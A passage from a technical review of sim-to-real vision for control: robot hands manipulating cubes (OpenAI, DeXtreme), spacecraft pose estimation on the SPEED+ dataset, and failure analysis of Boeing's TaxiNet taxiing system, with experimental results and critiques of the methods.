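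A clearer result is that the policy performed badly with estimated states if it had learned from nearly perfect ones. During training, the group added random errors to the exact state, some fixed throughout a trial, like the constant offsets in the aircraft example, and others changing at every step. Without these errors in training, the average with motion capture fell only from 18.8 to 15.1, but with vision it fell from 15.2 to 5.9.

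The paper describes the real pose errors as larger than this training noise, but the position errors may have been close to it. If the program applied its 5 mm of fixed noise to each coordinate separately, the block's apparent position was typically off by about 8 mm in training, compared with a real error of 9.27 mm.

### The Rubik's cube and automatic domain randomisation, 2019

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) kept the hand, the three cameras and the fingertip markers, but used a harder object. Existing software worked out the moves that would solve the cube, and the robot had to carry them out. To do this, the policy needed the angles of the six faces as well as the cube's position and orientation.

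When this system's estimator was trained on renders without domain randomisation, its orientation error was 3.95 degrees in simulation and 128.83 degrees on real photographs. Random guessing would give an average error of about 126 degrees. With randomisation, the error was higher in simulation, at 6.52 degrees, but only 7.81 degrees on the photographs. Choosing between the two networks by their simulated orientation errors would therefore have meant choosing the one that failed on real photographs.

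The group's main contribution was a way to set the randomisation ranges automatically, which they called automatic domain randomisation. Each quantity on the list, such as the distance of a light or the gloss of a material, has a lower and an upper limit. For the estimator, the ranges start with no width at all. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick one quantity at random and fix it at its lower or upper limit.
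2. Draw all the other quantities from their current ranges and measure how well the network performs.
3. After enough such tests at that limit, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the limit back inwards.

The estimator's performance is the share of images on which every output falls within a target error. Training continues on scenes drawn from the current ranges, so the renders become more varied as the network improves. People no longer have to choose the ranges, but they still choose which quantities to vary.

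Setting the ranges automatically helped the policy far more than the estimator. On the older block task, a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges for physical properties such as friction and mass reached 2.7 targets on average, while one trained for the same time with automatic ranges reached 13.3. For the estimator on the same task, automatic ranges reduced the real-world orientation error only from 5.19 to 5.09 degrees and the position error from 8.53 to 7.85 mm.

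The gains on the Rubik's cube were also modest. The real orientation error fell from 7.81 to 7.48 degrees, and the error in the angle of the top face fell from 15.92 to 13.83 degrees. By then the orientation error in simulation was 15.76 degrees, about twice the real one, so the renders had become harder than the photographs. Earlier versions from the same training run, trained with narrower ranges, had larger real orientation errors than the hand-tuned estimator. Because the ranges widened as training went on, the later improvement could have come from more variety, longer training or both. The robot also worked inside an enclosure, which may have left little visual variation for wider ranges to cover.

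Most of the experiments measured the face angles with sensors inside the cube, which sent them by Bluetooth with an average error of about 6 degrees. The alternative was to estimate the angles from images of an ordinary cube with a corner cut out of each centre sticker. The cuts were needed because an uncut sticker looks the same after every quarter turn, so one image is not enough to determine a face's absolute angle.

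With the sensor cube, the best policy averaged 26.8 moves per trial and completed a full 43-move scramble, equivalent to solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials. When the same policy received the face angles from the cameras, it averaged 12.8 moves and completed no full scramble. This is better evidence than the 2018 comparison that estimating the state from images hurts performance, because the difference is larger relative to the variation between trials. The ten vision-only trials still relied on motion capture for the fingertips.

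### DeXtreme and its five million renders, 2022

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), mostly at the chip maker NVIDIA, used no motion capture in *DeXtreme*. They worked in an open laboratory with three ordinary cameras and a cheaper four-fingered hand that had position sensors in its joints.

Their network found the cube in each picture and marked its eight corners, and a geometric calculation then turned the corners into a pose. The system projected this pose back into the picture and ignored any camera for which the projected corners disagreed with the marked ones. This gave at least a crude check on each estimate, which the factory estimators in the previous section lacked. Because the geometry was separate from the network, the estimator was also not tied to one camera layout, so the group could rearrange the cameras.

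The training set contained 5 million renders, produced in just under a day. For domain randomisation, the simulator varied the colours, gloss, lighting, camera position and image noise. It also left the hand out of a quarter of the images. Data augmentation then changed the finished renders during training, so one render could serve as many different training examples. Each image had a 60% chance of a new background and a 50% chance each of blur, rotation, cropping, changed brightness and contrast, and a patch pasted in from another image. Motion blur takes a long time to render, so the group added it to the finished images instead.

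When the estimator was unreliable on the real robot for certain positions of the cube in the hand, the group reproduced those positions in the simulator and rendered more images around them, with more varied lighting. The training set still contained no photographs, but this was a mild form of domain adaptation because the choice of renders depended on failures on the real robot.

The published errors, 5.3 degrees in orientation and between 1.9 and 6.9 mm along each axis, come from 50,000 simulated images because, without motion capture, there were no precise real poses to compare against. The real-world evidence for the estimator is how well the hand worked.

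Fingers often hid parts of the cube, and the pose estimate sometimes jumped. To prepare the policy for this, the group replaced the cube's pose with a completely random one at some steps in simulation. They drew the probability of replacement anew for each episode, between 0 and 30%. The policy had a memory, so it could learn to rely less on a pose that did not fit the preceding ones. The small errors added in 2018 would not have prepared a policy for an estimate on the wrong side of the hand.

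On three days, the best policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 targets over ten trials, and its longest run was 112. With hand-chosen physics ranges, the averages were between 10.0 and 14.8. OpenAI's 2018 vision system had averaged 15.2, but its count was capped at 50 and it used a different hand, so we can't infer much about the estimators from the comparison.

The group observed informally that pose estimation became much harder without the letters on the cube's coloured faces, because yellow faces could look white under the laboratory's lights. They also observed that the best policies tended to enclose the cube in the fingers, which hid the letters from every camera. These policies still performed better overall. But in simulation, the pose errors did not depend on whether the letters were visible, so training did not directly penalise hiding them.

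### An estimator trained through the frozen policy, 2026

The hand systems prepared the policy for errors in the estimate. Shcherba and colleagues instead leave the policy unchanged and train the estimator to avoid the errors that most affect the policy's actions. At first, training penalises only errors in the estimated state. The weight then shifts steadily towards the difference between the policy's action given the estimate and its action given the true state. Calculating how to reduce that difference requires a differentiable policy, meaning one where the effect of small input changes on the output can be calculated.

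They tested the method on five simulated tasks. In the sphere task, an arm has to bring a ball to rest against one of its own links. In the cube task, it pushes a cube across a table to a given position and angle. In the two tray tasks, it tilts a tray until two balls reach their targets; only one of the trays has a spiral wall. In the last task, a four-fingered hand reorients a cube. They compared the method with networks trained to imitate the policy's actions directly from images. The table gives success rates in per cent over 1,000 episodes and includes the strongest of these networks for each task.

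| Task | Policy on true state | Estimator, state errors only | Estimator, state and action errors | Imitation from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 96.2 | 85.2 | 94.8 | 49.6 |
| Cube on table | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 6.1 |
| Tray with spiral | 96.8 | 90.0 | 92.7 | 36.4 |
| Open tray | 84.6 | 28.9 | 64.1 | 11.5 |
| Cube in hand | 82.6 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 0.7 |

Training on action errors helped most on the open tray, where the ordinary estimator left the most room for improvement. It did not help with the cube in the hand, where the estimator that reached 79%, compared with under 1% for imitation, was trained on state errors alone.

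Training on action errors from the start usually failed. On the sphere task, one of three runs reached 94.6%, while the other two stayed below 6%, with estimates that were off by metres. This is probably because the policy's sensitivities are informative only near states it has experienced. A randomly initialized network produces estimates far from those states, so the calculated corrections are of little use until training on state errors has brought the estimates closer.

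The simulated test episodes used the same rendering as the training images, with domain randomisation switched off. The scores in the table therefore compare training methods on familiar images and do not measure performance under a distribution shift. The evidence on unfamiliar images comes from a separate experiment, in which the group trained an estimator for the table-top cube on randomised renders and used it on a real arm.

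The real arm reached the goal within 40 seconds in 19 of 25 trials (76%). The group restarted two further attempts after a safety check stopped the arm, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 70.4%. In simulation, with newly drawn randomisation and unseen backgrounds, the same system succeeded in 99.2% of episodes. Successful trials took an average of 78 steps on the real arm, compared with 26 in simulation.

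In four of the six failures, the arm ran out of time, and in the other two it pushed the cube out of the workspace. Shcherba and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to physics. The real cube turned too far or not far enough in response to the same actions, especially when the policy pivoted it on a corner for a sharp turn. The cube was polystyrene, and its corners became dented and rounded over the trials. Small errors in the estimated state also contributed, and sometimes left the arm repeating a movement without progress.

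This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not measure how much of the loss came from vision. The group tracked the cube's pose with printed tags to detect success, so they could have compared the vision estimates with the t
ag poses, or run the policy on the tag poses as OpenAI had done with motion capture. They report neither. They also did not use the real arm to test an estimator trained without randomisation or the effect of different lighting. With 25 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 91%. The result supports domain randomisation as part of a working system, but does not show how much it contributed.

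### Keeping the policy or replacing it with an image-based one

The main alternative to keeping the state-based policy is teacher-student distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the state-based teacher's actions from camera images. Only the student runs on the robot, so the deployed policy is end-to-end.

The table's large margins favour keeping the policy, but most of them seem to come from the difficulty of imitation and have little to do with vision. In the cube-in-hand task, networks that imitated the policy from the true state, without images, succeeded in at most 7% of episodes, even with larger networks and three times the training. On the spiral tray, by contrast, three times the training raised such a network's success rate from 23.6% to 83.2%, so part of the original gap was due to slow learning.

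The imitators also learned from a fixed set of recordings. Distillation systems for robot hands often let the student act, then train it on the actions the teacher would have taken in the states the student reaches. This gives the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and the recordings contain few examples of such recovery. Shcherba and colleagues describe this method but do not compare against it, so their results are good evidence against imitating recorded actions on these tasks but weaker evidence against distillation in general.

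A policy trained on the true state may choose actions that make the state hard to estimate. Röstel, Pitz and colleagues (2023) report in *Estimator-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Robust Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation* that training the policy and the estimator separately and joining them only at test time performs poorly. Their robot hand turns objects without cameras and infers the object's pose from its finger joints. In one failure, the policy held a cube with two fingers, and the cube tipped by an unpredictable amount. The policy could have corrected for this if it had been given the exact state, but the estimator could not determine which way up the cube was. In another failure, the estimated height of the cube drifted until the hand dropped it.

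They solved this by training the policy and the estimator together. The policy starts with the true state and gradually switches to the estimates, while the estimator learns from the movements the policy produces. Training episodes also end when the estimated orientation is more than 45 degrees off, which discourages actions that make the estimator lose track of the object.

The problem should be milder with cameras, since a new picture can usually correct an old error. Röstel and colleagues make the same distinction, and OpenAI's and NVIDIA's hands did work with separately trained estimators and policies. But those policies were trained with artificial errors added to the state, which approximates training with the estimator itself and takes less computation. This approximation ignores how the errors depend on what the hand does, which can lead to behavior like that of the DeXtreme policies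 that hid the cube's letters from every camera. Training with the real estimator would include that dependence, but it would require rendering images for every step of the policy's training.

Distillation does not automatically avoid this problem either. A teacher that always receives the exact state does not need to keep the object in view, so a student that copies its actions will not learn to do so. The student can, however, use image details that are missing from the state, such as the spiral wall on the tray.

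The retained policy makes it easier to find out why a robot fails under new lighting, because an engineer can feed the policy a measured state, as OpenAI did, and see whether performance recovers. A distilled policy does not allow this substitution. These experiments do not show whether the retained policy would also fail less often under new lighting, because none of them tested both designs under the same visual change.

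## A satellite's pose estimated under laboratory sunlight

When a robot hand drops a cube, the cause may be either vision or physics. Satellite pose estimation tests vision more directly. A network trains on clean renders of one known satellite, then estimates the satellite's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera) from photographs of a physical model under bright lamps. Only one satellite is in view and no controller is involved, so the errors come almost entirely from lighting, surfaces and rendering.

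The intended use is a spacecraft that approaches an old satellite to refuel it, repair it or remove it from orbit. The satellite may be broken or have no docking aids, so the approaching craft has to work out the satellite's pose by itself. A camera can do this with less mass and power than other sensors. For comparison, Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, cite a laser sensor from an earlier docking mission that weighs at least 12 kg and draws about 71 watts. But no atmosphere softens the sunlight in orbit, so shadows are black and metal surfaces can overexpose the camera. It is also impossible to collect thousands of labelled photographs of the target in advance.

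### The SPEED+ images

In *SPEED+* (2021), Park, Märtens and colleagues at Stanford University and the European Space Agency (ESA) published 59,960 renders of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission, and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model of it. About 48,000 of the renders are for training and the rest are held out. Half of all the renders have the Earth in the background.

In the Stanford laboratory, one robot arm held the model and another moved the camera. For the 6,740 "lightbox" photographs, diffuse panels imitated sunlight reflected from the Earth. For the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs, an arc lamp imitated direct sunlight from one of three places. Twelve tracking cameras followed infrared markers on the model and the camera, and the robot arms supplied a second measurement. The combined measurements gave the true pose to within millimetres and a fraction of a degree at close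 range, but the position error could reach a centimetre at longer range.

The group rendered the images with the laboratory camera's measured properties and with poses that cover those in the photographs, so the state s has much the same distribution in training and testing. The shift is mostly in x, and it includes differences in materials as well as lighting, since the satellite model's printed solar cells and black foil don't look like their rendered versions.

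Park and colleagues edited the photographs to remove the robot arm and the lamps. In the lightbox set, they cut out the model and placed it in front of stars or the Earth. In the sunlamp set, they kept the glow around the model, because an exact cut-out would have revealed an outline that the glare had hidden. They also discarded about 7% of the sunlamp photographs, including those with too much glare for a person to estimate the pose even roughly, so the test excludes the worst lighting.

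### How to read the pose score

Most results on SPEED+ use one number per image, which ESA's *Scoring* (2021) defines as

score = orientation error in radians + position error / distance to the satellite

Orientation errors below 0.169 degrees and position errors below 2.173 mm per metre of distance count as zero, because the laboratory could not measure more finely. The final score is the average over all images, and lower is better.

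A network called SPNv2, for example, has a lightbox score of 0.122. Of this, 0.097 is the mean orientation error in radians (5.58 degrees), and 0.025 is the position error as a fraction of distance, or about 15 cm for a satellite 6 m away.

The score counts an error of one degree the same as an error of 1.7% of the distance, regardless of how sensitive the controller using the estimate is to each. The average also depends heavily on rare large errors. An estimate that has the satellite back to front adds 3.14 to the score for that image, so one such image in a hundred raises the average by 0.031, about as much as the entire score of the best current networks.

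### What a network trained only on renders loses

Park and colleagues trained three existing networks on the renders. SPN selects from a list of possible orientations. KRN locates 11 keypoints, such as corners and antennas, and passes them to a geometric solver, much as DeXtreme did with the corners of its cube. HigherHRNet does the same but produces a heatmap for each keypoint, showing how likely it is to be at each place in the image. The table gives mean orientation errors in degrees.

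| Network and training images | Held-out renders | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPN, renders | 7.8 | 65.1 | 93.0 |
| KRN, renders | 3.7 | 44.5 | 81.0 |
| HigherHRNet, renders | 1.5 | 34.7 | 47.8 |
| KRN, laboratory photographs | – | 6.2 | 5.3 |

KRN's mean position error on the sunlamp set was 14.6 m. The satellite was never much more than 10 m away, so some of the estimates must have been off by more than the distance to the satellite.

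The bottom row gives results for KRN trained on labelled photographs and tested on others from the same set. It did no worse on the sunlamp photographs than on the lightbox ones. Most of the sunlamp photographs evidently contain enough information to determine the pose, and the networks in the upper rows failed because the photographs looked different from their training images.

Two standard remedies helped KRN only a little. Style augmentation uses a second network to repaint a render with a random texture and tone while leaving the satellite's shape roughly intact. This reduced the orientation errors to 36.1 and 62.9 degrees. A form of domain adaptation used unlabelled laboratory photographs to train the estimator to produce internal features that a classifier could not use to distinguish renders from photographs. With this method, the errors were 33.6 and 65.4 degrees.

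### The 2021 competition

ESA and Stanford ran the Satellite Pose Estimation Competition on these images from October 2021 to March 2022, and *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021* reports 36 participating teams. The teams had the labelled renders and all the laboratory photographs without their true poses, and could choose whether to train on the photographs. According to ESA's *Challenge* (2021), mission developers would not normally have such images before launch, but the organisers released them to attract participants and allow a wider range of methods.

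The two sets had separate rankings. Under ESA's *Rules* (2021), each team could submit twice a day, and the public rankings used only part of the test set until the deadline. These limits made it harder to tune a network by trial and error against the final score.

The team TangoUnchained won the lightbox category with an orientation error of 3.19 degrees and a score of 0.073, and lava1302 won the sunlamp category with an error of 2.73 degrees and a score of 0.059. Each came third in the other category, so neither team was best under both kinds of light. In the lightbox category, lava1302's error was 6.66 degrees. Both winning errors were well below those of KRN trained on labelled photographs.

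Church and Nikolian report that the top entrants all used some of the laboratory photographs in training. The team VPU, second in both categories, describes its method in *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022). The team trained a network on the renders, using information about the satellite's 3D structure, took the network's own estimates on the photographs as provisional labels, and then trained it further on those labels. The competition was therefore mainly a test of domain adaptation, and its results do not show how well a network would do in orbit before it had images from there to train on.

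### SPNv2 and its several tasks

In *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation*, Park and D'Amico (2022) trained Stanford's SPNv2 network on renders alone, then adjusted it on unlabelled photographs, and measured its errors after each stage.

SPNv2 has one shared encoder, which turns an image into internal features, followed by several sets of output layers called heads. One head finds the satellite and estimates its pose directly, another produces keypoint heatmaps, and a third marks which pixels belong to the satellite. Sharing the encoder is meant to favor information that helps with every task, such as the satellite's shape and pose, over peculiarities of the renders that might help with only one.

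The results support this. With the heatmap head alone, the orientation error was 10.1 degrees on the lightbox set and 16.0 on the sunlamp set. Adding the direct pose head reduced the errors to 7.6 and 14.8 degrees, and adding the pixel-marking head reduced them to 6.4 and 10.9. The direct pose head did much worse by itself, at 20.3 and 34.9 degrees. Later direct estimators have had similar trouble. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) reports 12.3 and 18.3 degrees for its best version. Keypoints probably transfer better because the network only has to locate the points, and the solver's geometry is the same under any light.

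Data augmentation made an even larger difference. Park and D'Amico added one kind at a time to the full network, applying each to a training image with 50% probability. The orientation errors, in degrees, were:

| Augmentations in training | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, blur and noise | 21.0 | 60.5 |
| The same with random erased patches | 20.7 | 74.3 |
| The same with sun flares | 8.6 | 27.0 |
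| The same with style augmentation | 6.4 | 10.9 |

These averages leave out solutions that placed the satellite outside the camera's view or more than 50 m away, which affected 60 sunlamp images in the second row and 4 in the last.

Changing brightness and adding noise was far from enough, as Garcia's group also found on the robot arm. The larger gains came from changes that imitate glare or replace the surface texture. Style augmentation did little for KRN, and because each augmentation was added to the earlier ones, the table does not show what it would have done without the flares. Park and D'Amico had both worked on SPEED+. They confined the flares and the erased patches to the area around the satellite to imitate the lamp's glare and deep shadows, so they chose the augmentations with some knowledge of the test conditions.

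Errors on held-out renders would have been a poor guide to choosing among versions of SPNv2. Two versions of the same size differed only in how they rescaled the encoder's internal signals. The version that used averages collected over many images had an error of 0.99 degrees on renders and 11.1 degrees on the sunlamp set. The version that used averages from the current image alone had errors of 1.22 and 28.0 degrees. A third version, more than four times as large, also used only the current image and had a sunlamp error of 10.4 degrees.

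### Adjustment on unlabelled photographs

The second stage is meant to run on board, once the spacecraft has its own pictures of the target. For each pixel, the pixel-marking head estimates a probability p that the pixel belongs to the satellite. The method adjusts the encoder to reduce

−Σ p log p

summed over the pixels. This quantity, the entropy, is close to zero when every p is near 0 or 1, so reducing it makes the network more decisive about the satellite's outline. It requires no true poses and no stored renders, and it changes fewer than 1% of the encoder's parameters, all of them in the layers that rescale its signals.

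After 4,096 photographs, the large version's average orientation error had fallen from 8.0 to 5.6 degrees on the lightbox set, but only from 10.4 to 9.8 on the sunlamp set. Its average position error fell by about 7 cm on both. Even so, its estimates for many individual sunlamp images became worse. The smaller version improved at first, but after nearly 8,000 lightbox images it was less accurate than before the adjustment.

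A likely reason is that the method adjusts the network to be more confident, and the network can become more confident about a wrong outline. In the laboratory, the hidden labels showed when to stop. A spacecraft in orbit would lack such labels and need another way to detect that the adjustment had begun to do harm. Computing time is another obstacle, since one adjustment step with the smaller version took about a second on a desktop processor.

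### The best scores in 2026

Since the competition, networks trained only on renders have overtaken those that also used laboratory photographs. The table gives orientation errors in degrees, mostly as collected by Church and Nikolian. EagerNet is a 2023 method that needs only an approximate 3D model of the target. SPNv3, the successor to SPNv2, comes from Park and D'Amico's *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024).

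| Method | Laboratory photographs in training | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner in each category, 2022 | yes | 3.19 | 2.73 |
| SPNv2 after adjustment | yes | 5.58 | 9.79 |
| EagerNet | no | 1.75 | 2.66 |
| SPNv3, three large networks combined | no | 2.03 | 3.40 |
| Church and Nikolian, three networks combined | no | 1.17 | 1.56 |

Church and Nikolian kept SPNv3's general design but replaced its encoder with DINOv3, a much larger vision model that Meta had trained on unlabelled images. They trained a small number of added parameters on the SPEED+ renders. When they left the encoder unchanged and trained only the heatmap layers, a smaller DINOv3 made orientation errors above 30 degrees on 18% of lightbox and 29% of sunlamp photographs. With the added parameters, these rates fell below 0.5%. A small modern encoder with the same kind of added parameters had mean errors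 of about 8 and 9 degrees, so the size of the encoder seems to matter too.

Some of the advantage over earlier work may come from the test procedure. Church and Nikolian used the true poses to crop each photograph around the satellite, as SPNv3 did, while EagerNet and the competition entries had to find the satellite themselves. They also chose settings by their results on the two test sets, which is common practice because SPEED+ has no separate photographs for choosing them. When they instead chose settings on half of the photographs and tested a single network on the other half, the errors were 1.22 and 1.52 degrees, so choosing settings on the test sets probably had little effect. The best result combines twelve passes through large networks per image, but a single pass through one network still gave 1.34 and 1.84 degrees. A pass took 134 milliseconds at 32 watts on a small computer of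 a type that has flown in space.

The confidence values were more useful than those in BMW's factory tests. In many of the large errors, the network had mirrored the nearly symmetrical satellite. The heatmap peaks were usually much lower in these cases, with a median of 0.31 on the lightbox set compared with 0.92 for correct estimates. Discarding the 2% of photographs with the lowest confidence removed every error above 30 degrees from the single-pass results. Church and Nikolian found this cut-off using the same photographs. A mission would have to set it without knowing whether the confidence values meant the same thing in orbit.

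### From the laboratory to orbit

ESA describes the laboratory photographs as a "weaker surrogate" for images taken in space. Direct evidence is limited to 25 photographs of Tango from the PRISMA mission. Park and colleagues trained KRN five times on renders and found that its scores were distributed roughly the same way on the flight photographs as on the laboratory sets. This suggests that the shift from renders to laboratory photographs is about as severe as the shift from renders to flight photographs, at least for a network that performs poorly on both.

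The remedies had different effects on the flight photographs than in the laboratory. Style augmentation reduced KRN's orientation error in flight from 86 to 21 degrees, but by only about a fifth on the laboratory sets. It also increased the position error in flight from 2.6 to 4.1 m, after reducing it in the laboratory. The smaller SPNv2, before any adjustment, had an orientation error of 5.2 degrees in flight, which was better than on either laboratory set. Judging from the reported score, its position error of 1.57 m was about 12% of the distance, three to four times the relative error in the laboratory. The different flight camera may account for part of the increase, but 25 images are too few to be certain.

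The laboratory lighting was also simpler than in orbit, because each photograph used either the panels or the lamp, while a real satellite can receive direct sunlight and light from the Earth at the same time. The model has visible infrared markers and mounting holes that the renders lack, which could make the laboratory test slightly harder than it should be.

Newer datasets address some of these limits. *SPIN* (2024) provides a tool for making more realistic renders, and Stanford University offers SHIRT, a set of laboratory images taken along rendezvous trajectories. Sequences matter because light changes slowly during an approach. Church and Nikolian's best system made errors above 30 degrees on only 13 of 9,531 photographs, often in near-darkness or strong glare. SPEED+ draws its poses at random, so these failures appear in isolation. On a real approach, the same glare could last for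 many frames and make the estimates wrong in all of them.

A navigation filter combines successive pose estimates with a model of how the two spacecraft move. It could reject a single mirrored pose fairly easily, but a long run of them would be much harder to reject, especially if they were consistent with each other. Park and D'Amico left connecting SPNv2 to such a filter for future work, and none of the scores above come from a spacecraft that steered by the estimates.

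## An aircraft that steers by its estimated distance from the runway centreline

TaxiNet, the experimental Boeing system behind the steering example in the opening section, has to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline using a single camera, whereas the satellite networks only had to estimate poses in still photographs. Its tests run in closed loop, so they show which estimation errors take the aircraft off course. Several groups have traced such errors to specific features in the image, including a shadow and a painted marking.

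These results all come from the flight simulator X-Plane, and TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for deployment. X-Plane also rendered the training images, so the results don't test how a network trained on renders performs with a real camera. Differences in light and location within the simulator still made the network fail often.

### The system and its versions

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the sideways distance from the centreline, known as the cross-track error, and the heading error. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

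The networks used for this task differ considerably in size, so success rates from different studies are not directly comparable. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed one with 24 layers in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). Julian and colleagues built a much smaller one that receives only an 8 × 16 greyscale image.

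### Searching for scenes in which the aircraft fails

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) found failures in the network, diagnosed them and retrained it. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers a version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so they had to work out its weaknesses from its behaviour. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from that copy.

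The group described the test scenes in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random properties. The aircraft started up to 2,000 m along the runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction, at any time between 6 am and 6 pm. The type of cloud and the amount of rain also varied, and two thirds of the scenes were dry.

A toolkit called VerifAI ran the tests. For each test, it took these steps:

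1. Draw a value for each of the six properties.
2. Set up the scene in X-Plane and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds.
3. Calculate the margin by which the run met or missed the requirement.
4. Store the six values and the margin as one row of a table.

An aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline already exceeds Boeing's 1.5 m limit, so for these runs the group required it to come within 1.5 m during the first 10 seconds and then stay there. With the controller and taxiing speed from the opening section, an aircraft that started 8 m out and pointed 30 degrees away from the line would still be about 3 m out after 10 seconds, even with perfect estimates, so the controller or the speed must have been different in these runs.

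In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft using TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them.

### From failed runs to their causes

The group then plotted the margin against each property. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. Its performance was similar along most of the runway, but between about 1,350 and 1,500 m the aircraft typically ended up more than 30 m from the centreline. Another runway crosses at about 1,450 m, and in images from there it hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

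The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness alone couldn't be the problem, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The group compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter.

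To test whether the shadow was responsible, they ran tests at different times of day, with and without shadows, keeping the sky clear and the starting position fixed. With shadows, performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon. When they switched off shadow rendering in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared. This is good evidence that the shadow caused them, because nothing else changed. Such evidence would be very hard to get on a real runway, where the shadow can't be removed without changing the sunlight.

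The failures in these plots could be due to either the network or the controller, since a controller that responds too slowly could also fail to bring the aircraft back from a large offset. The group therefore repeated the failed runs using the simulator's true offset and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures all depended on wrong estimates.

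OpenAI's comparison of vision with motion capture used the same idea, but its robot hand often dropped the block even with accurate poses, so the TaxiNet result is much clearer. A better controller might still have tolerated some of the same errors, for example by averaging several estimates.

### Retraining on wider and harder scenes

Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on new renders, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same. They trained two networks on scenes from the same Scenic program as the tests, which amounts to domain randomisation over time, weather and position. They sampled the scenes for one network at random and for the other with a Halton sequence, which covers the ranges more evenly. For a third network, they over-represented the places where the aircraft had the most trouble.

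| Training scenes | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Varied, random draws | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| Varied, with more from hard places | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from variety alone. Performance became consistent throughout the day and under every type of cloud, although nobody had added extra images of shadows or dim mornings. Because the training and test scenes now came from the same distribution, the improvement from 55% to 82% shows how much the earlier gaps in the training set had hurt performance, but not how the new network would handle conditions outside the program's ranges.

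The difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance. The fall in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large to be explained by chance in the test runs, assuming each network had a similar number of runs. But each figure comes from one trained network, so random variation in training could explain part of the fall.

Broad sampling did not solve the problem at the intersection. For the third network, 50% of the images came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from 20%, and 35% came from the first 400 m, which was also difficult, up from 20%. The total number of images was fixed, so the share from between 400 and 1,200 m fell from 40% to 10%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, it did worse than with broad sampling.

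The group also took the network that had reached 82%, enlarged its training set by 20% and trained it for another 20 passes through the data. The success rate rose to 85% with more images from the general program. It stayed at 82% with images from a distribution that VerifAI had learned by searching for failures, and fell to 73% with images of the intersection only.

The group doesn't explain this fall, and the share of intersection images can't account for it alone. The published proportions imply that the 200 m around the intersection supplied about a quarter of the images both in this enlarged set and in the set that produced the 86% result. The 86% network was trained from scratch, while the 73% network continued from an earlier one. The 86% set also included extra images from the start of the runway. Either difference might explain the fall, but the experiments don't separate them, and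 again there was only one network of each kind.

Targeted data can therefore help or do harm, so an engineer who adds it needs to retest the whole operating range. Comparing the result with that from adding an equal number of ordinary images is also useful. Without that comparison, the images from the learned failure distribution would have seemed harmless, even though adding ordinary images instead would have gained three percentage points.

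In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) report a better result from further training on failures. They selected the added data carefully, and the training made their controller more robust to the known failures. They recommend repeating the process because each round can introduce new failures.

Even the best network in the 2020 study failed 14% of the time. More data may have limited value at the intersection, because images with obscured markings contain less information about the aircraft's position.

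### Mapping the unsafe starting points

Random runs can miss failures that occur only from a few starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead calculated the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within a given time. A state consisted of the aircraft's offset, its distance along the runway and its heading.

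They divided each of these three quantities into 101 values, which gave about a million states. For each state, they rendered the image, passed it through the network and the steering law, and stored the resulting turn rate. This produced the induced state policy from the opening section in the form of a table. They then calculated

V(s) = min l(s(τ)) over all times τ up to the limit

where s(τ) is the aircraft's state at time τ after starting from s, and l is its distance from the runway's edge, counted as negative once it is off the runway. The tube contains every state for which V is zero or less.

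The calculation works backwards in time on the grid, so it needs no images beyond those in the table. Rendering the images, computing the tube and isolating the failures took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every grid state would have taken about 67.5 days. The result is approximate because it depends on the grid, and it covers only 150 m of one runway under fixed conditions.

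They also calculated the tube for a perfect estimator. Some states are unsafe even then, such as when the aircraft is at the edge and pointing outwards. Subtracting these leaves the states that are unsafe because of errors in the visual estimate. Many were close to the edges, where an aircraft pointing away from the centreline has little of the runway in view. There were more on the right side than on the left because the camera is on the right wing.

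One failure started 110 m along the runway, where the estimator mistook a marking on the side strip for the centreline. The aircraft followed the marking and left the runway. The problem was the marking's resemblance to the centreline rather than poor light. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft completed its task from the same starting point. Random simulation took 145 attempts on average to find this failure once.

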